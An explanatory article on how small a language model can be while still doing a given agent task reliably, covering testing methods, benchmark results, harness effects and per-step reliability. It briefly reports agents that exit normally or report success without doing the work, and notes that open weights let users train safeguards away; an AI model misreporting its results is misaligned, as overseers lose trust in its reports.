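# How fast the smallest model able to do a given agent task is shrinking

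## Small models, agent tasks and the minimum capable model

A language model is a program that generates text. An agent is a program that gives a language model a goal and a set of tools, carries out the actions the model requests, and feeds back the results. Companies use agents to answer customers, write and test software, and move records between systems. Until recently, most of this work needed models too large to run outside a data centre. During 2026, several developers released models that can do a good part of it on a laptop or a single graphics card. The minimum capable model for a task is the smallest model that completes the task reliably enough, and for many tasks it has been getting smaller. How fast it shrinks affects what agents cost and who can run them without a provider's knowledge.

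### Models and their sizes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes models of this type as networks of simple processing units whose connections differ in strength. Each strength is a number, called a weight or parameter, and training adjusts these numbers when the model makes mistakes. A model's size is usually given as its number of parameters, in billions (B). Models process and generate text as tokens, fragments that are on average a little shorter than an English word.

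An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that most such releases leave out the training data and process. They also point out that a developer who keeps a model closed can still release its weights later, but cannot recall them after release.

A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into sub-networks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. It still has to keep all its parameters in memory, but it uses only the active ones to process a given token. The label 118B-A8B means 118 billion total parameters, of which 8 billion are active.

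Quantization and distillation help make capable models small. Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits, often about 4 instead of the usual 16, which introduces some rounding error. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the documentation for a model with 29.6B parameters, lists a quantized file of 16.8 GB for graphics cards with 24 GB of memory; the full-precision version needs 64 GB hardware. Meta puts the average loss of accuracy across 15 benchmarks at 1.0%. Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from its much larger Muse Spark and then trained it further, according to Raj's *Muse Glimmer*.

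There is no agreed size limit for a small model. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from Nvidia, defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and runs fast enough there to serve one user's agent. In 2025 that included most models under 10B parameters. Sharma and Mehta (2025), in *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, set the limit at about 12B, with exceptions up to 20B. As of late 2026, the limit is roughly 40B after compression. Some of the progress that people credit to small models therefore comes from applying the label to larger ones, which is a good reason to track parameter counts instead.

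Three open-weight models show what fits on a laptop in late 2026. Alibaba published Qwen3.8-27B, a dense model with 27B parameters, on 14 August. Its main 16-bit version takes up about 55.6 GB (Diario TI, *Alibaba abre Qwen3.8-27B para despliegues en infraestructura propia*), so it too needs compression to fit most laptops. Muse Glimmer, also from August, is also dense. Inkling 2 Mini, which Thinking Machines Lab released on 20 November, is a mixture-of-experts model with 26.4B parameters in total and 3.4B active, and it takes up about 20 GB (Constantin, 2026, *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim*). For comparison, Alibaba's largest model of the same generation has 2.4 trillion parameters, nearly ninety times as many as Qwen3.8-27B.

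### An agent at work

Suppose an airline passenger asks to move a flight from Tuesday to Thursday. The harness, the program around the model, sends the model this message along with instructions and descriptions of three tools, which look up a booking, return the rules of a fare, and submit a change. The model can only generate text and can't access the airline's database itself, so it writes a request in a fixed format that names the look-up tool and gives the booking reference. The harness runs the look-up and adds the booking record to the text the model receives next.

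The record shows an economy fare. The model requests the rules for that fare, and the harness returns them. Passengers may change flights free of charge up to 24 hours before departure. No tool checks whether that deadline has passed, so the model has to compare the departure time in the record with the present time. If it gets this right, it requests the change, receives a confirmation and generates a reply to the passenger, and then the harness stops.

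Each of these four rounds can go wrong. The model can copy the reference incorrectly, skip the rule, compare the wrong times, or report success after the last tool has returned an error. Only some of these mistakes look like failures of general intelligence. Sharma and Mehta argue from public benchmarks of tool use that accuracy depends more on correct tool arguments and strict adherence to the format than on parameter count. If they are right, small models should catch up first on this type of work.

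### Defining the minimum capable model

Let N(m) be the number of parameters of a model m, and S(m) the share of attempts at a task in which m succeeds, with a given harness and a given budget of steps and tokens. With a pass mark p, the minimum capable model at date t is the one that attains

min N(m), over all models m available at date t with S(m) ≥ p.

N counts all parameters, not only the active ones, because all of them have to fit in memory. The minimum capable model depends on the task, the pass mark, the harness, the budget and the date. A claim such as "a 9B model can handle bookings" has no definite meaning until someone states all five.

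The table shows this for the airline agent and four imaginary models, with invented success rates. In the first row, the task is to move one passenger's flight, and the pass mark is 80%. The model has a budget of 10 steps and 8,000 tokens, and the harness rejects badly formed requests and prompts it to try again. Each later row changes only one of these conditions.

| What changes | 4B | 9B | 27B | 120B | Minimum capable model |
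|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 61% | 84% | 92% | 96% | 9B |
| Pass mark: 95% | 61% | 84% | 92% | 96% | 120B |
| Task: a family of four with two types of fare | 15% | 44% | 71% | 86% | 120B |
| Harness: no check on requests | 38% | 69% | 88% | 95% | 27B |
| Budget: 30 steps and 40,000 tokens | 82% | 90% | 95% | 97% | 4B |
| Date: a year later, with a new 4B model | 87% | 84% | 92% | 96% | 4B |

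Raising the pass mark multiplies the required model size by thirteen, even with the same set of models. The right mark depends on how serious a failure would be. An 80% mark might be acceptable for an airline whose staff review every change, but probably not for one that lets the agent act alone.

The harness may have a larger effect than in the invented example. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested Google's Gemma-4-31B in three set-ups. The model succeeded on 46.1% of tasks as a terminal agent, which acts on business software directly through commands and code, 25.0% as a web agent, which works through the software's web pages, and 23.4% as a tool-use agent, which picks from prepared tools. With a pass mark of 40%, it would count as capable only as a terminal agent. Neither of the other two set-ups was consistently better. Across two small models, the tool-use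 agent beat the web agent in three of six pairings of model and platform.

A token budget that is too small can make a model look less capable than it is. Muse Glimmer reasons at length before it answers, and Meta warns that a request that runs out of tokens returns no answer and no error message, so a test counts it as a wrong answer. The budget is easy to misjudge because parallel requests can share it. In one of Meta's example commands, four requests share 131,072 tokens, which leaves 32,768 for each. A tester who overlooks this could conclude that the task needs a larger model when raising the token budget would be enough.

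The minimum capable model for a task depends on the date, because new models keep arriving. According to The Decoder's *Qwen3.6-27B beats much larger predecessor on most coding benchmarks*, Alibaba reported in April 2026 that its dense Qwen3.6-27B beat the earlier Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on nearly every coding benchmark in its own tests. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the smaller model scored 59.3 and the larger one 52.5. Boykis (2026), in *Running local models is good now*, describes a 26B-A4B model from Google's Gemma 4 family that split a script into five or six modules and wrote unit tests on her own computer. She says such jobs were impossible for local models six months earlier. Her account gives impressions rather than measurements, but her computer dates from 2022, so a better machine cannot explain the change.

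The minimum capable model only has to be good enough for the task, even if larger models do it better. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* discusses the objection that a large model will always understand language better than a small one of the same generation, and plenty of evidence supports that objection. An airline that needs 80% can accept it and still use the 9B model. If the task, pass mark, harness and budget stay fixed, the minimum size among open-weight models can only fall or stay level over time, because developers cannot recall released weights and every release adds a candidate. If someone finds that a task needs a larger model than it did last year, either one of those four conditions has changed or one of the two measurements was wrong.

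The minimum is also limited to models that exist. A 2B model might be able to do the airline's task if a developer trained one for it, so the figure is an upper bound on the size the task requires.

### Size, training compute and price

Three quantities are involved when a given level of ability is said to be getting "cheaper" or "smaller", and they can change independently. People often use the two words as if they meant the same thing.

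A model's size determines how much memory it takes to run. The minimum capable model is a measure of size. Researchers who compare many models at once use a related measure, capability density, which is the size a reference model would need to get the same scores, divided by the model's actual size. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Price is what a user pays to have a task done.

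A common rule of thumb for training compute is six operations per active parameter per token of training text. By that rule, a dense 40B model trained on 2 trillion tokens and a dense 4B model trained on 20 trillion require the same training compute, about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. But the 4B model needs a tenth of the memory and roughly a tenth of the compute for each token it generates. A developer who expects heavy use therefore has good reason to train a small model for much longer than its size would suggest. In that case, the model size needed for a task falls while the training compute does not. Distillation complicates the accounting further because training the larger model also took compute.

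Inkling 2 Mini, for example, runs its middle layers three times for each token, which adds computation without adding parameters. Constantin reports that in Thinking Machines Lab's own tests, leaving out the loops saved 7.5% of the training cost, but the resulting model needed 2.4 times as much computation in operation to do equally well. The company also removed two-thirds of the model's experts during training and then retrained what was left on a trillion tokens from a larger internal model, so the final size of 26.4B parameters is a poor guide to what it took to produce the model.

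A newer model can need less memory but more compute per token. Between the two Alibaba models above, total parameters fell from 397B to 27B, a factor of almost fifteen, while active parameters rose from 17B to 27B. The newer model fits on far more machines, but each token takes about 60% more arithmetic.

Price also depends on factors such as how busy the provider's hardware is and what competitors charge. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* gives the cost of serving a 7B model as 10 to 30 times lower than that of a 70B to 175B model, counting delay, energy and arithmetic. That is the provider's cost per unit of work, but customers care about the bill for a finished task. Sharma and Mehta therefore propose measuring the cost per successful task, which is total cost divided by the number of tasks that end in a correctly formatted output and a tool call that runs without error.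 A tool call can run without error and still move the wrong passenger's flight, so a careful buyer would count only correct outcomes. Suppose a small model costs a tenth as much per token, uses four times as many tokens and succeeds half as often. Its cost per success is then 0.1 × 4 ÷ 0.5, or 80% of the large model's, so it saves 20% per success, compared with 90% per token.

This case may become more common. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from later stages of training and extra computation during use, rather than from size alone. A small model that reaches the pass mark by reasoning at length needs less memory than a larger one, but not necessarily less time or money.

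### Who needs the estimate

Developers who build agents need to know the minimum capable model so they can choose which one to use. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) observe in *AgentFloor* that most calls an agent makes to its model are short and routine. A developer who sends every call to the largest available model pays for ability that most calls do not use. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested 16 open-weight models between 0.27B and 32B, alongside OpenAI's GPT-5, on 30 tasks in six tiers of difficulty. Small and mid-sized models were sufficient for much of the short, structured tool use. The case for a large model was strongest where the agent had to plan over many steps and keep to constraints throughout. Developers therefore need a separate minimum for each part of the job, usually measured by price.

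For people concerned with oversight, model size matters most. When a company offers a model only through its own servers, it can watch for abuse, refuse requests and close accounts. Tse and colleagues explain that once developers release the weights, they can no longer observe what people do with the model or trace misuse to its source, and users can train the safeguards away. Releasing the weights also lets a clinic keep patient data on its premises or a village without reliable internet run an agent at all. The largest open-weight models still take substantial computing power and expertise to serve and modify, so Tse and colleagues expect their misuse to stay concentrated among well-resourced actors. This barrier depends on model size, so for any particular task it lasts only until the minimum capable model fits on hardware that ordinary people own.

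Rules that apply only to frontier models can miss the moment when a small model gains a risky ability. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to open-weight models whose abilities in risky domains approach or match the best available. Meta's own definition of frontier AI excluded Muse Glimmer because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark, though Meta assessed its risks anyway. The threshold for such rules rises as the best models improve, so an ability that is covered one year can fall outside the rules by the time a model that runs on a laptop has it.

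## Finding the smallest model that passes a given task

An agent that rebooks a flight correctly on one attempt can copy the booking reference wrongly on the next. Finding the smallest model that can do a task therefore requires running each candidate many times, and the result depends partly on the number of runs.

### The procedure

The tester first chooses a family of tasks, such as all requests to move one passenger's flight, and a pass mark. It is best to choose both before seeing any results, because afterwards the tester can easily pick a mark that a favoured model just clears.

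The tester should then judge success by what the agent did and ignore what it reports. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, ran small models on 18 tasks that each required the agent to leave certain files on disk. Of 357 usable runs, 127 left none of the required files. In 85 of those, the agent program still exited normally, so a tester who treated a normal exit as success would have counted them as passes.

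The check also has to catch models that pass by doing nothing. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou et al., 2026) tested nine models inside a working home-automation agent. Of 116 requests to operate a device, 39 were impossible, usually because the building had no such device, and the right response was to take no action. The smallest model, Qwen3.5 0.8B, returned an empty list of actions for all 116 and so scored 33.6%. For tasks like this, it makes sense to set separate pass marks for requests the agent should carry out and those it should refuse.

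The tester then lists the available models by total parameters, notes how far each one is compressed, and gives them all the same harness and the same budget of steps and tokens. It is safest to start with the smallest model and work upwards without skipping any. Starting with a mid-sized model and testing smaller ones only if it passes would save time, but this is reliable only if every model larger than a passing one also passes, which is often not the case. In the home-automation test, Qwen3.5 4B handled 50.9% of the device requests correctly, while the smaller Qwen3.5 2B handled 62.1%.

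Each candidate attempts the tasks repeatedly, and the minimum capable model is the smallest one whose 95% confidence interval for its success rate lies entirely at or above the pass mark. The interval is a range of possible true success rates, calculated so that about 95% of such ranges would contain the true rate if the tester repeated the whole test many times. Under this rule, a model that isn't good enough will rarely pass a short test by luck.

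### How many runs this takes

The Wilson interval is a standard formula for the confidence interval of a success rate. If a model succeeds in k of n independent runs, the lower end of its 95% Wilson interval reaches the pass mark p exactly when

k/n ≥ p + 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With a pass mark of 80% and 20 runs, the right-hand side is 97.5%, so the model must succeed on every run, since 19 successes is only 95%. With 125 runs, the right-hand side falls to 87.0%, so the model needs at least 109 successes. The last column of the table gives the chance that a model with a true success rate of 90% passes the test.

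| Runs | Successes needed to clear 80% | As a share | Chance that a 90% model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 100% | 12% |
| 50 | 46 | 92% | 43% |
| 125 | 109 | 87.2% | 88% |
| 500 | 418 | 83.6% | over 99% |

Even a perfect score is not enough with 15 runs or fewer. To clear a stricter mark of 95%, a model needs at least 73 runs without a failure.

Models whose true success rate is close to the pass mark take the most runs to judge. In the invented airline example, the 9B model had a true success rate of 84%, and the tester would need about 385 runs for an even chance of confirming that it passes. After a shorter test, the tester would probably report the 27B model, which is three times as large, as the minimum. Short tests therefore tend to make the minimum capable model look larger than it is, and two studies of the same models can disagree simply because one used more runs.

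Errors in the other direction are rarer, but they become more likely as more models are tested. A model whose true rate is just below the mark has about a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If sixteen candidates were all in that position, the chance that at least one would pass is about a third. Because the procedure picks the smallest model that passes, it tends to select these lucky passes. Running the selected model again on fresh tasks guards against this and takes little extra testing.

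### Minimum sizes on AgentFloor

Among public studies, AgentFloor (Karmakar and Chatterjee, May 2026) comes closest to applying this procedure. Its 30 tasks are divided into six successive tiers of five, and each tier adds one new demand. The agent uses eight tools on a small made-up database, for example to search records, check a constraint or submit a decision. The benchmark uses no live websites or outside services that could change between runs, and models are unlikely to have seen the tasks in training.

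Each task comes in five wordings. The 16 open-weight models attempted every wording five times, for 125 runs per model and tier and 12,000 in all. GPT-5 made 274 runs in the main comparison. The rest of the 16,542 scored runs come from experiments with altered prompts, budgets and settings. A run passes only if the final answer is right, the agent used the required tools in the required order, anything it submitted was valid, and it did nothing forbidden, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist.

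The table gives the size of the smallest open-weight model whose interval clears each pass mark, next to the best open-weight score on the tier and GPT-5's score.

| Tier | What the task demands | Step limit | 60% | 70% | 80% | Best open-weight score | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Following instructions without tools | 1 | 0.6B | 0.6B | 4B | 100% | 80% |
| A | One tool call | 2 | 1.7B | 3B | 3B | 96% | 98% |
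| B | Two tool calls, the second using the result of the first | 4 | 2B | 2B | none | 84% | 82% |
| C | Choosing the next step from an intermediate result | 6 | none | none | none | 59% | 51% |
| D | Combining sources and recovering from conflicts | 8 | none | none | none | 36% | 42% |
| E | Long plans under lasting constraints | 10 | none | none | none | 16% | 10% |

At a passing threshold of 80%, the smallest model that passes is Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano 4B for following instructions and Mistral's Ministral 3 3B for single tool calls. No model reaches 80% on two-tool chains, and none reaches 60% on the three hardest tiers. As the tiers get harder, the minimum size stays at or below 4B until no model up to 32B passes.

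The paper gives inconsistent sizes for the smallest model that passes two-tool chains at 80%. The size is under 5B in one chart's caption but 32B in a note inside the same chart. Neither matches the scores in the table, which are correct. The best models on that tier, Ministral 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, scored 84%, with an interval from 78% to 90%, and the 32B model scored 72%. The text also states that models under 5B are enough for following instructions at any pass mark up to 90%, but the interval of the best of them starts at 87%. The smallest model that passes at 90% there is Mistral Small 3.2, with 24B parameters, so raising the pass mark from 80% to 90% multiplies the minimum size by six.

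An empty cell in the table does not mean that the task needs a larger model, because even GPT-5's interval clears 80% only on single tool calls. Averaged over all tiers, Google's Gemma 4 26B and GPT-5 passed 60.0% and 59.6% of 270 matched runs, which Karmakar and Chatterjee call equivalent within a ten-point margin they had set in advance. At their assumed price of $0.50 an hour for a desktop Mac, each pass cost about a fifteenth as much with Gemma. But Gemma was 20 points ahead on following instructions and 10 points behind on long plans, where it passed no runs.

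### Five tasks per tier

These minimums are less certain than 125 independent runs would make them. All models ran at a temperature of zero, which means they always chose the most probable next token, so repeated runs of one prompt often give the same result. If all five repeats of each prompt agreed, the 125 runs would amount to 25 distinct trials, and every score would be a multiple of 4%. Of the 96 scores for open-weight models, 85 are multiples of 4%.

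By the Wilson formula, a model needs 24 successes out of 25 to clear 80%, so Nemotron's 92% and Ministral's 88% would fall short. The minimum for single tool calls would rise only from 3B to 4B, because the 4B Gemma 4 model scored 96%. The claim that models of 3B to 4B can handle single tool calls therefore holds up fairly well. For following instructions, the minimum would rise from 4B to 24B, which means the 4B figure could be too low by a factor of six.

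Karmakar and Chatterjee calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the existing results and seeing how much the average varies. They resampled wordings and repeats but kept the same five tasks. The intervals therefore cover other wordings of these tasks, but a developer usually wants to know about other tasks of the same kind. If each task counts as a single trial, even five passes out of five give a lower limit of only 57%. A lower limit above 80% would require at least 16 tasks per tier, all passed.

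A single task can change a tier's score a lot. All nine of GPT-5's instruction-following failures came from the same task, an incident summary, and lowered its score by 20 points. GPT-5 had used technical terms that the keyword check did not recognise. Karmakar and Chatterjee argue that the harness was not at fault, because much smaller models passed the same task. That shows the task can be passed, but not whether GPT-5's summaries were wrong or just worded differently.

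Larger models also did not reliably score higher. Ministral 3 14B scored 24% on single tool calls and 28% on two-tool chains, while the 8B version scored 84% on both. A 4B model was the best open-weight model on the tier that combines several sources. Karmakar and Chatterjee say they do not fully understand these results. Mistral Small 3.2 scored 93% on single calls but 16% on two-tool chains, and they suspect a mismatch between the model's tool-call format and the one the software requires.

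If they are right, the 16% is a poor measure of the model's ability. AgentFloor counts a tool call only if it arrives through the provider's tool-calling channel, so a correct call written as ordinary text scores nothing. The rule is defensible, since the smallest capable model always depends on the harness. Still, a tester who sees a strong model's score drop sharply on a slightly harder task should read some transcripts before trying a larger model, because the fix may take only a few lines of code.

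### How the harness changes the answer

Small changes to the instructions can determine whether a model passes. One task in AgentFloor's hardest tier involves putting together a set of purchases. Ministral 3 8B failed it in all five runs. It used the right tools in the right order but then wrote its answer as text instead of calling the tool that submits a decision. When Karmakar and Chatterjee added a sentence to its instructions saying it must call that tool, the model passed five runs out of five. The same sentence did not help four other models, including GPT-5, because they went wrong before that step.

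The effect of other changes depended on the model or the task. Switching off step-by-step reasoning raised the 32B Qwen3 model's score on two-tool chains by 12 points, but lowered the 14B model's by 12 and the 8B model's by 9. Doubling GPT-5's step limit raised its pass rate on the purchasing task, where the limit was tight, from one in nine to four in nine, but made no real difference elsewhere.

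Karmakar and Chatterjee tested four models with a prompt to plan first, then act, then submit, and it lowered the overall score of all four. The losses ranged from 5 points for Gemma 4 26B to 33 for Ministral 3 8B. The planning instructions prohibited tool calls until the next stage. Ministral wrote a careful plan, then gave a final answer without starting the work. Plan-first prompts are commonly recommended, but a tester who used one here would have overestimated the model size the tasks require.

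Changing the whole harness can matter more than changing any single instruction. Wang and Huang tested four models between 0.75B and 4.7B with five harnesses, scoring each run from 0 to 1 with partial credit. The 0.75B model averaged 0.012 with the weakest harness and 0.664 with the strongest, Mingbird, which Wang and Huang built for small models. If passing means an average score of at least 0.6, the smallest model that passes is 0.75B with Mingbird, 3.7B with pi (a minimal harness with four tools), and 4.7B with the full products OpenCode and goose. None of the four models passes with mini-swe-agent, which requires the model to write shell commands.

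The first of those results was not reproduced when the runs were repeated. Two further collections of runs with the same model and harness, on partly different sets of usable tasks, averaged 0.503 and 0.431. Mingbird's lead over goose at 0.75B was more stable, at about 0.5 both times on the tasks that both harnesses completed. Wang and Huang developed both Mingbird and the task set, which calls for some caution, but they also report a result that counts against their own design. Mingbird's distinctive feature is a set of checks that must pass before the agent may declare its work finished. Switching the checks off made no clear difference to the score at any model size, whereas removing a simple rule against repeating the same call lowered the score by 0.411 at 0.75B.

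No harness is best for every model. *Blind Spots* (2026) compared several on command-line tasks. Qwen3.5-9B scored 43.1 with a harness written for small models and 25.0 with OpenHands, a general-purpose one. A third harness, in which the model types keystrokes into a live terminal, gave the large GLM-5.2 its best result and the small Tmax-9B its worst. Testing all candidates with the same harness is fair in that it treats them alike, but it can favour models that happen to suit that harness.

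Several researchers have asked whether a good harness helps small models more than large ones. If it does, better software alone would reduce the size of the smallest capable model over time. In *EFFGEN*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2026) built a harness for small models that shortens and simplifies prompts, estimates how hard a task is before starting, and splits up hard tasks. They tested it on 13 benchmarks with Qwen2.5 models from 1.5B to 32B and report larger gains for smaller models. EffGen's lead over the next-best alternative was 13.2 points at 1.5B and 6.0 at 32B.

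That pattern depends on what EffGen is compared with. Its gain over the same model with no agent framework barely changed with size, at 13.2 points for 1.5B, 12.3 for 7B and 12.7 for 32B. Its lead over competing frameworks shrinks because they made the 1.5B model worse than no framework but start to help at larger sizes. The effect of EffGen's individual parts does depend on size. Removing prompt simplification lowered the score by 11.2 points at 1.5B and 2.4 at 32B, while removing the difficulty estimate lowered it by 3.6 and 7.9. Small models seem to gain most from simpler prompts, and large ones from better decisions about when to split a task.

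EffGen shows how much a harness can make up for model size. The 7B model with EffGen averaged 63.1%, ahead of the 32B model without a framework at 58.3%. However, most of the 13 benchmarks consist of questions with short answers, which are quite different from agent tasks such as booking flights. On GAIA, a set of tasks that require several tools, scores move in steps of one in 32, so the 1.5B model's rise from 3.1% to 9.4% amounts to two more tasks solved.

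Wang and Huang conclude that their four model sizes cannot settle whether the effect of the harness grows or shrinks with size, and the earlier studies they review conflict. In Starace's comparison of five models, the most capable one gained the most from a better harness on the harder questions. Hu and colleagues tested ten models and found that more capable models gained less when repairing reported software faults but more when the coding work was more open-ended. For now, a forecaster should not assume that better harnesses will close the gap between small and large models. For a single task, it is sensible to try a few harnesses with each candidate model, choose the best on one set of tasks, and run the final test on another.

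### Models as released and after fine-tuning

So far the candidates have been models as their developers released them. A company with a fixed task can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of that task. This can make the minimum size much lower, and it can't raise the minimum because the company can still use the original model.

*Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling* (2025) reports a 77.55% pass rate for a 0.35B-parameter model fine-tuned on tool calls. That would still miss an 80% mark, and the write-up is promotional. By comparison, the released version of FunctionGemma 270M, which is similar in size, failed every run on AgentFloor. The two tests differ, so the comparison gives only a rough indication of what fine-tuning can do.

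*ZeroHero* (2026) goes further and trains models with fewer than 10 million parameters from scratch, at first on demonstrations by a large model. Its agents carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation, where they ask the user questions, and play Crafter, a survival game. In some cases they succeeded more often than the models that provided the demonstrations, which had up to 30B parameters and were up to 3,000 times larger. However, each agent learns only one environment and could not do the airline's tasks.

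The minimum for models as released is the size of the smallest model a developer can use for the task today without fine-tuning. The minimum after fine-tuning also depends on the number of examples available and the developer's training budget, so anyone who reports it should state both. It is meaningful only if the test tasks were not among the training examples. When someone publishes the fine-tuned weights, that model counts as a released model, and the two minimums become equal for that task.

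### Do small models suffice for most agent calls?

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, an Nvidia position paper by Belcak and colleagues, makes the best-known case that small models can handle many of an agent's calls. It argues that an agent's instructions confine the model to a narrow part of what it can do, so much of a large model's breadth goes unused. The surrounding program accepts only one format, and it is cheap to train a small model to stick to it. An agent can also call different models for different steps, so the developer can keep a large model for calls that need open conversation or general reasoning.

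Belcak and colleagues also describe how to switch an agent to small models. The developer records the agent's calls, removes personal data, groups the calls into recurring types, and fine-tunes a small model for each type. As a rule of thumb, 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough. They estimate that specialised small models could take over about 60% of the calls in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40% in Open Operator, which automates workflows, and 70% in Cradle, which operates programs through their screens. They judged these percentages from what each agent uses its model for and did not test them by replacing any calls.

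Belcak and colleagues address the objection that a large model will always understand language better. They reply that a developer can fine-tune the small model or let it reason for longer, and that agents break complex problems into simple parts. The last reply is the weakest, because some model has to break the problem down, and that may be the hardest call the agent makes. If a large model makes that call, their argument for small models applies only to the remaining calls.

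Another objection is that specialised models may cost more to run. A provider can keep a general model busy with requests from thousands of customers, while a specialised model may sit idle for much of the day and still need maintenance. Belcak and colleagues accept that these costs could outweigh the savings from small size, depending on the case. They also grant that large models may stay dominant because the industry has already invested heavily in serving them.

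AgentFloor supports part of this argument. Models of about 3B to 4B parameters managed single tool calls without any fine-tuning, and the argument depends most on these calls. But Karmakar and Chatterjee did not count calls in any deployed system, so the paper does not show that such calls make up most of an agent's work. It also leaves out the specialised models at the centre of the proposal, so the failures on the harder tiers do not refute the proposal. Those failures are also weak evidence for using large models, because GPT-5 was nearly as unreliable on most of those tiers. On the longest tasks GPT-5 scored 10% and Gemma scored zero, but few companies would use either model at those rates.

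The home-automation study by Kasnesis and colleagues tests the proposal more directly, by applying it to a system already in use. They divided the system's work into five types of call and ran 280 cases. The best local model overall, Gemma 4 26B, was statistically indistinguishable from both hosted models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on four of the five types. The exception was writing code for the system's own unusual programming interface, where Gemma solved 40 of 50 cases, Haiku 47 and Sonnet all 50.

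Being "statistically indistinguishable" is easier than reaching a pass mark, because a test with only 28 to 50 cases for most types of call can easily miss a real difference. Under the 80% rule from this section, the smallest passing model for operating devices is Gemma 4 12B, with 95.7% of 116 cases. No local model passes on code, and even the hosted models fail on planning. For sorting requests by type, the best local result was 33 of 36, one short of passing, so a larger test might well change that result.

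Live tests by Kasnesis and colleagues support mixing models. They ran the system in three configurations, and one person judged the results. Excluding three cases affected by faults outside the models, the agent handled 39 of 43 requests when Sonnet did everything, and the same number when Sonnet did only the planning and coding, at 28% of the cost. With local models alone, it handled 35. In the offline test, operating devices accounted for 81% of the spending on the hosted model, because each of those calls includes a list of every device in the building. A 12B model could do that job, but it is still larger than the 10B limit that Belcak and colleagues had in mind in 2025. The best model below that limit, Gemma 4 E4B, got 81.9% of the device requests right, but would miss the 80% mark once the interval is taken into account.

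## How task length and persistence change which model is enough

In AgentFloor, models of 3B to 4B were enough for single tool calls, but no model up to 32B reached 60% on the three hardest tiers, which allow six to ten steps. Part of this drop occurs because an agent that must get every step right has more chances to fail on a longer task. A difference in reliability that hardly matters over two steps can therefore determine whether the agent succeeds over twenty. The rest of the drop depends on how the agent behaves when a task runs long or something goes wrong.

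### Reliability per step

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and a single wrong step spoils the task. The probability that it completes a task of L steps is then p^L. To reach a pass mark m, it needs

p ≥ m^(1/L).

With a pass mark of 80%, a model needs a success rate of 94.6% per step on the four-round flight change, 98.9% on a task of 20 steps, and 99.8% on one of 100 steps.

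To complete a task at least 80% of the time, an agent needs a per-step error rate no higher than roughly 0.22 divided by the number of steps, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task it can do. An agent that gets 95% of steps right can do tasks of 4 steps. At 99% it can do 22, and at 99.5% it can do 44, though the last two would score almost the same on a test of single steps. According to the literature review in Siraj and Barbati's *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026), *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) showed that small gains in single-step accuracy produce large gains in the length of task a model can complete. A small model that is slightly less reliable than a large one therefore falls far behind on long tasks, but it can also catch up quickly.

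Siraj and Barbati estimated per-step reliability for 15 open-weight models between 0.6B and 27B on two artificial tasks. In the order task, the agent keeps a running total while a customer adds and removes items. In the tools task, the agent changes a customer's account with one tool call per step. The tools return only "ok", so the agent must track the account's state itself, and about half the requests refer back to earlier ones. Each model did 15 runs of 150 steps on each task. A task of L steps counts as a success if the first L steps are all correct, so one run gives a result for every length up to 150.

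The table applies the formula to their estimates. It gives the smallest model reliable enough to finish 80% of tasks at the first attempt.

| Steps | Reliability needed per step | Order task | Tools task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.4% | 0.6B | 1.7B |
| 4 | 94.6% | 1.7B | 3B |
| 8 | 97.2% | 1.7B | 14B |
| 15 | 98.5% | 3B | 27B |

When the number of steps increases from 2 to 15, the smallest model able to do the task must be 16 times as large on the tools task and five times as large on the order task. The type of step matters as much as the number of steps. Llama 3.2 3B has the same estimated reliability on the order task as Qwen3.8 27B has on the tools task, 98.8%. Even on the same task, a larger model is not always more reliable. Ministral 3 3B was slightly more reliable with tools than Qwen3 8B. These are rough estimates because each model had only 15 runs on each task.

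### When a larger model becomes cheaper

A failed attempt still uses energy and time. If model a uses e_a per step and completes a task with probability p_a^L, it needs 1/p_a^L attempts on average for each success, so a completed task costs e_a × L ÷ p_a^L. Setting this equal to the same expression for a larger, more reliable model b gives the crossover length:

L* = ln(e_b/e_a) ÷ ln(p_b/p_a).

L* is the task length above which the larger model takes less energy, money or time per completed task than the smaller one. Each of these three measures has its own L*.

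Siraj and Barbati give an example in which the small model gets 95% of steps right and the large one 99%, but the small one uses a tenth of the energy per step. Over 20 steps, the small model completes 36% of its attempts and the large one 82%, which cuts the small model's advantage in energy per completed task from tenfold to about fourfold. The large model uses less energy per completed task once the task is longer than ln 10 ÷ ln(0.99/0.95), or about 56 steps.

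Neither model is reliable at the 56-step crossover, where the small model completes about 6% of its attempts and the large one 57%. On a 40-step task, the small model still uses about half as much energy per success, but it needs eight attempts on average to succeed. A developer can use the crossover to choose the model that uses less energy when failures are easy to spot and harmless to repeat. If the first attempt has to meet the pass mark, the minimum capable model changes much earlier, after 4 steps in this example.

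The crossover, L*, is very sensitive to the small model's reliability. Raising that reliability from 95% to 98% moves L* from 56 to 227 steps. The formula also assumes that every failed attempt runs to the end. If the harness stopped each attempt at the first error, the original crossover would move from 56 to about 81 steps.

To test the formula, Siraj and Barbati ran all 15 models on one graphics card with 16 GB of memory and measured its power draw 20 times a second. They observed 88 energy crossovers between pairs of models. For 72 of them, the formula's prediction fell within the 95% interval around the observed crossover. This result is encouraging but not a strong test, because the predictions came from the same runs as the observations and some of the intervals are wide. For example, Ministral 3 8B and Qwen3.8 27B crossed at 49 steps on the tools task, with an interval from 23 to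 88.

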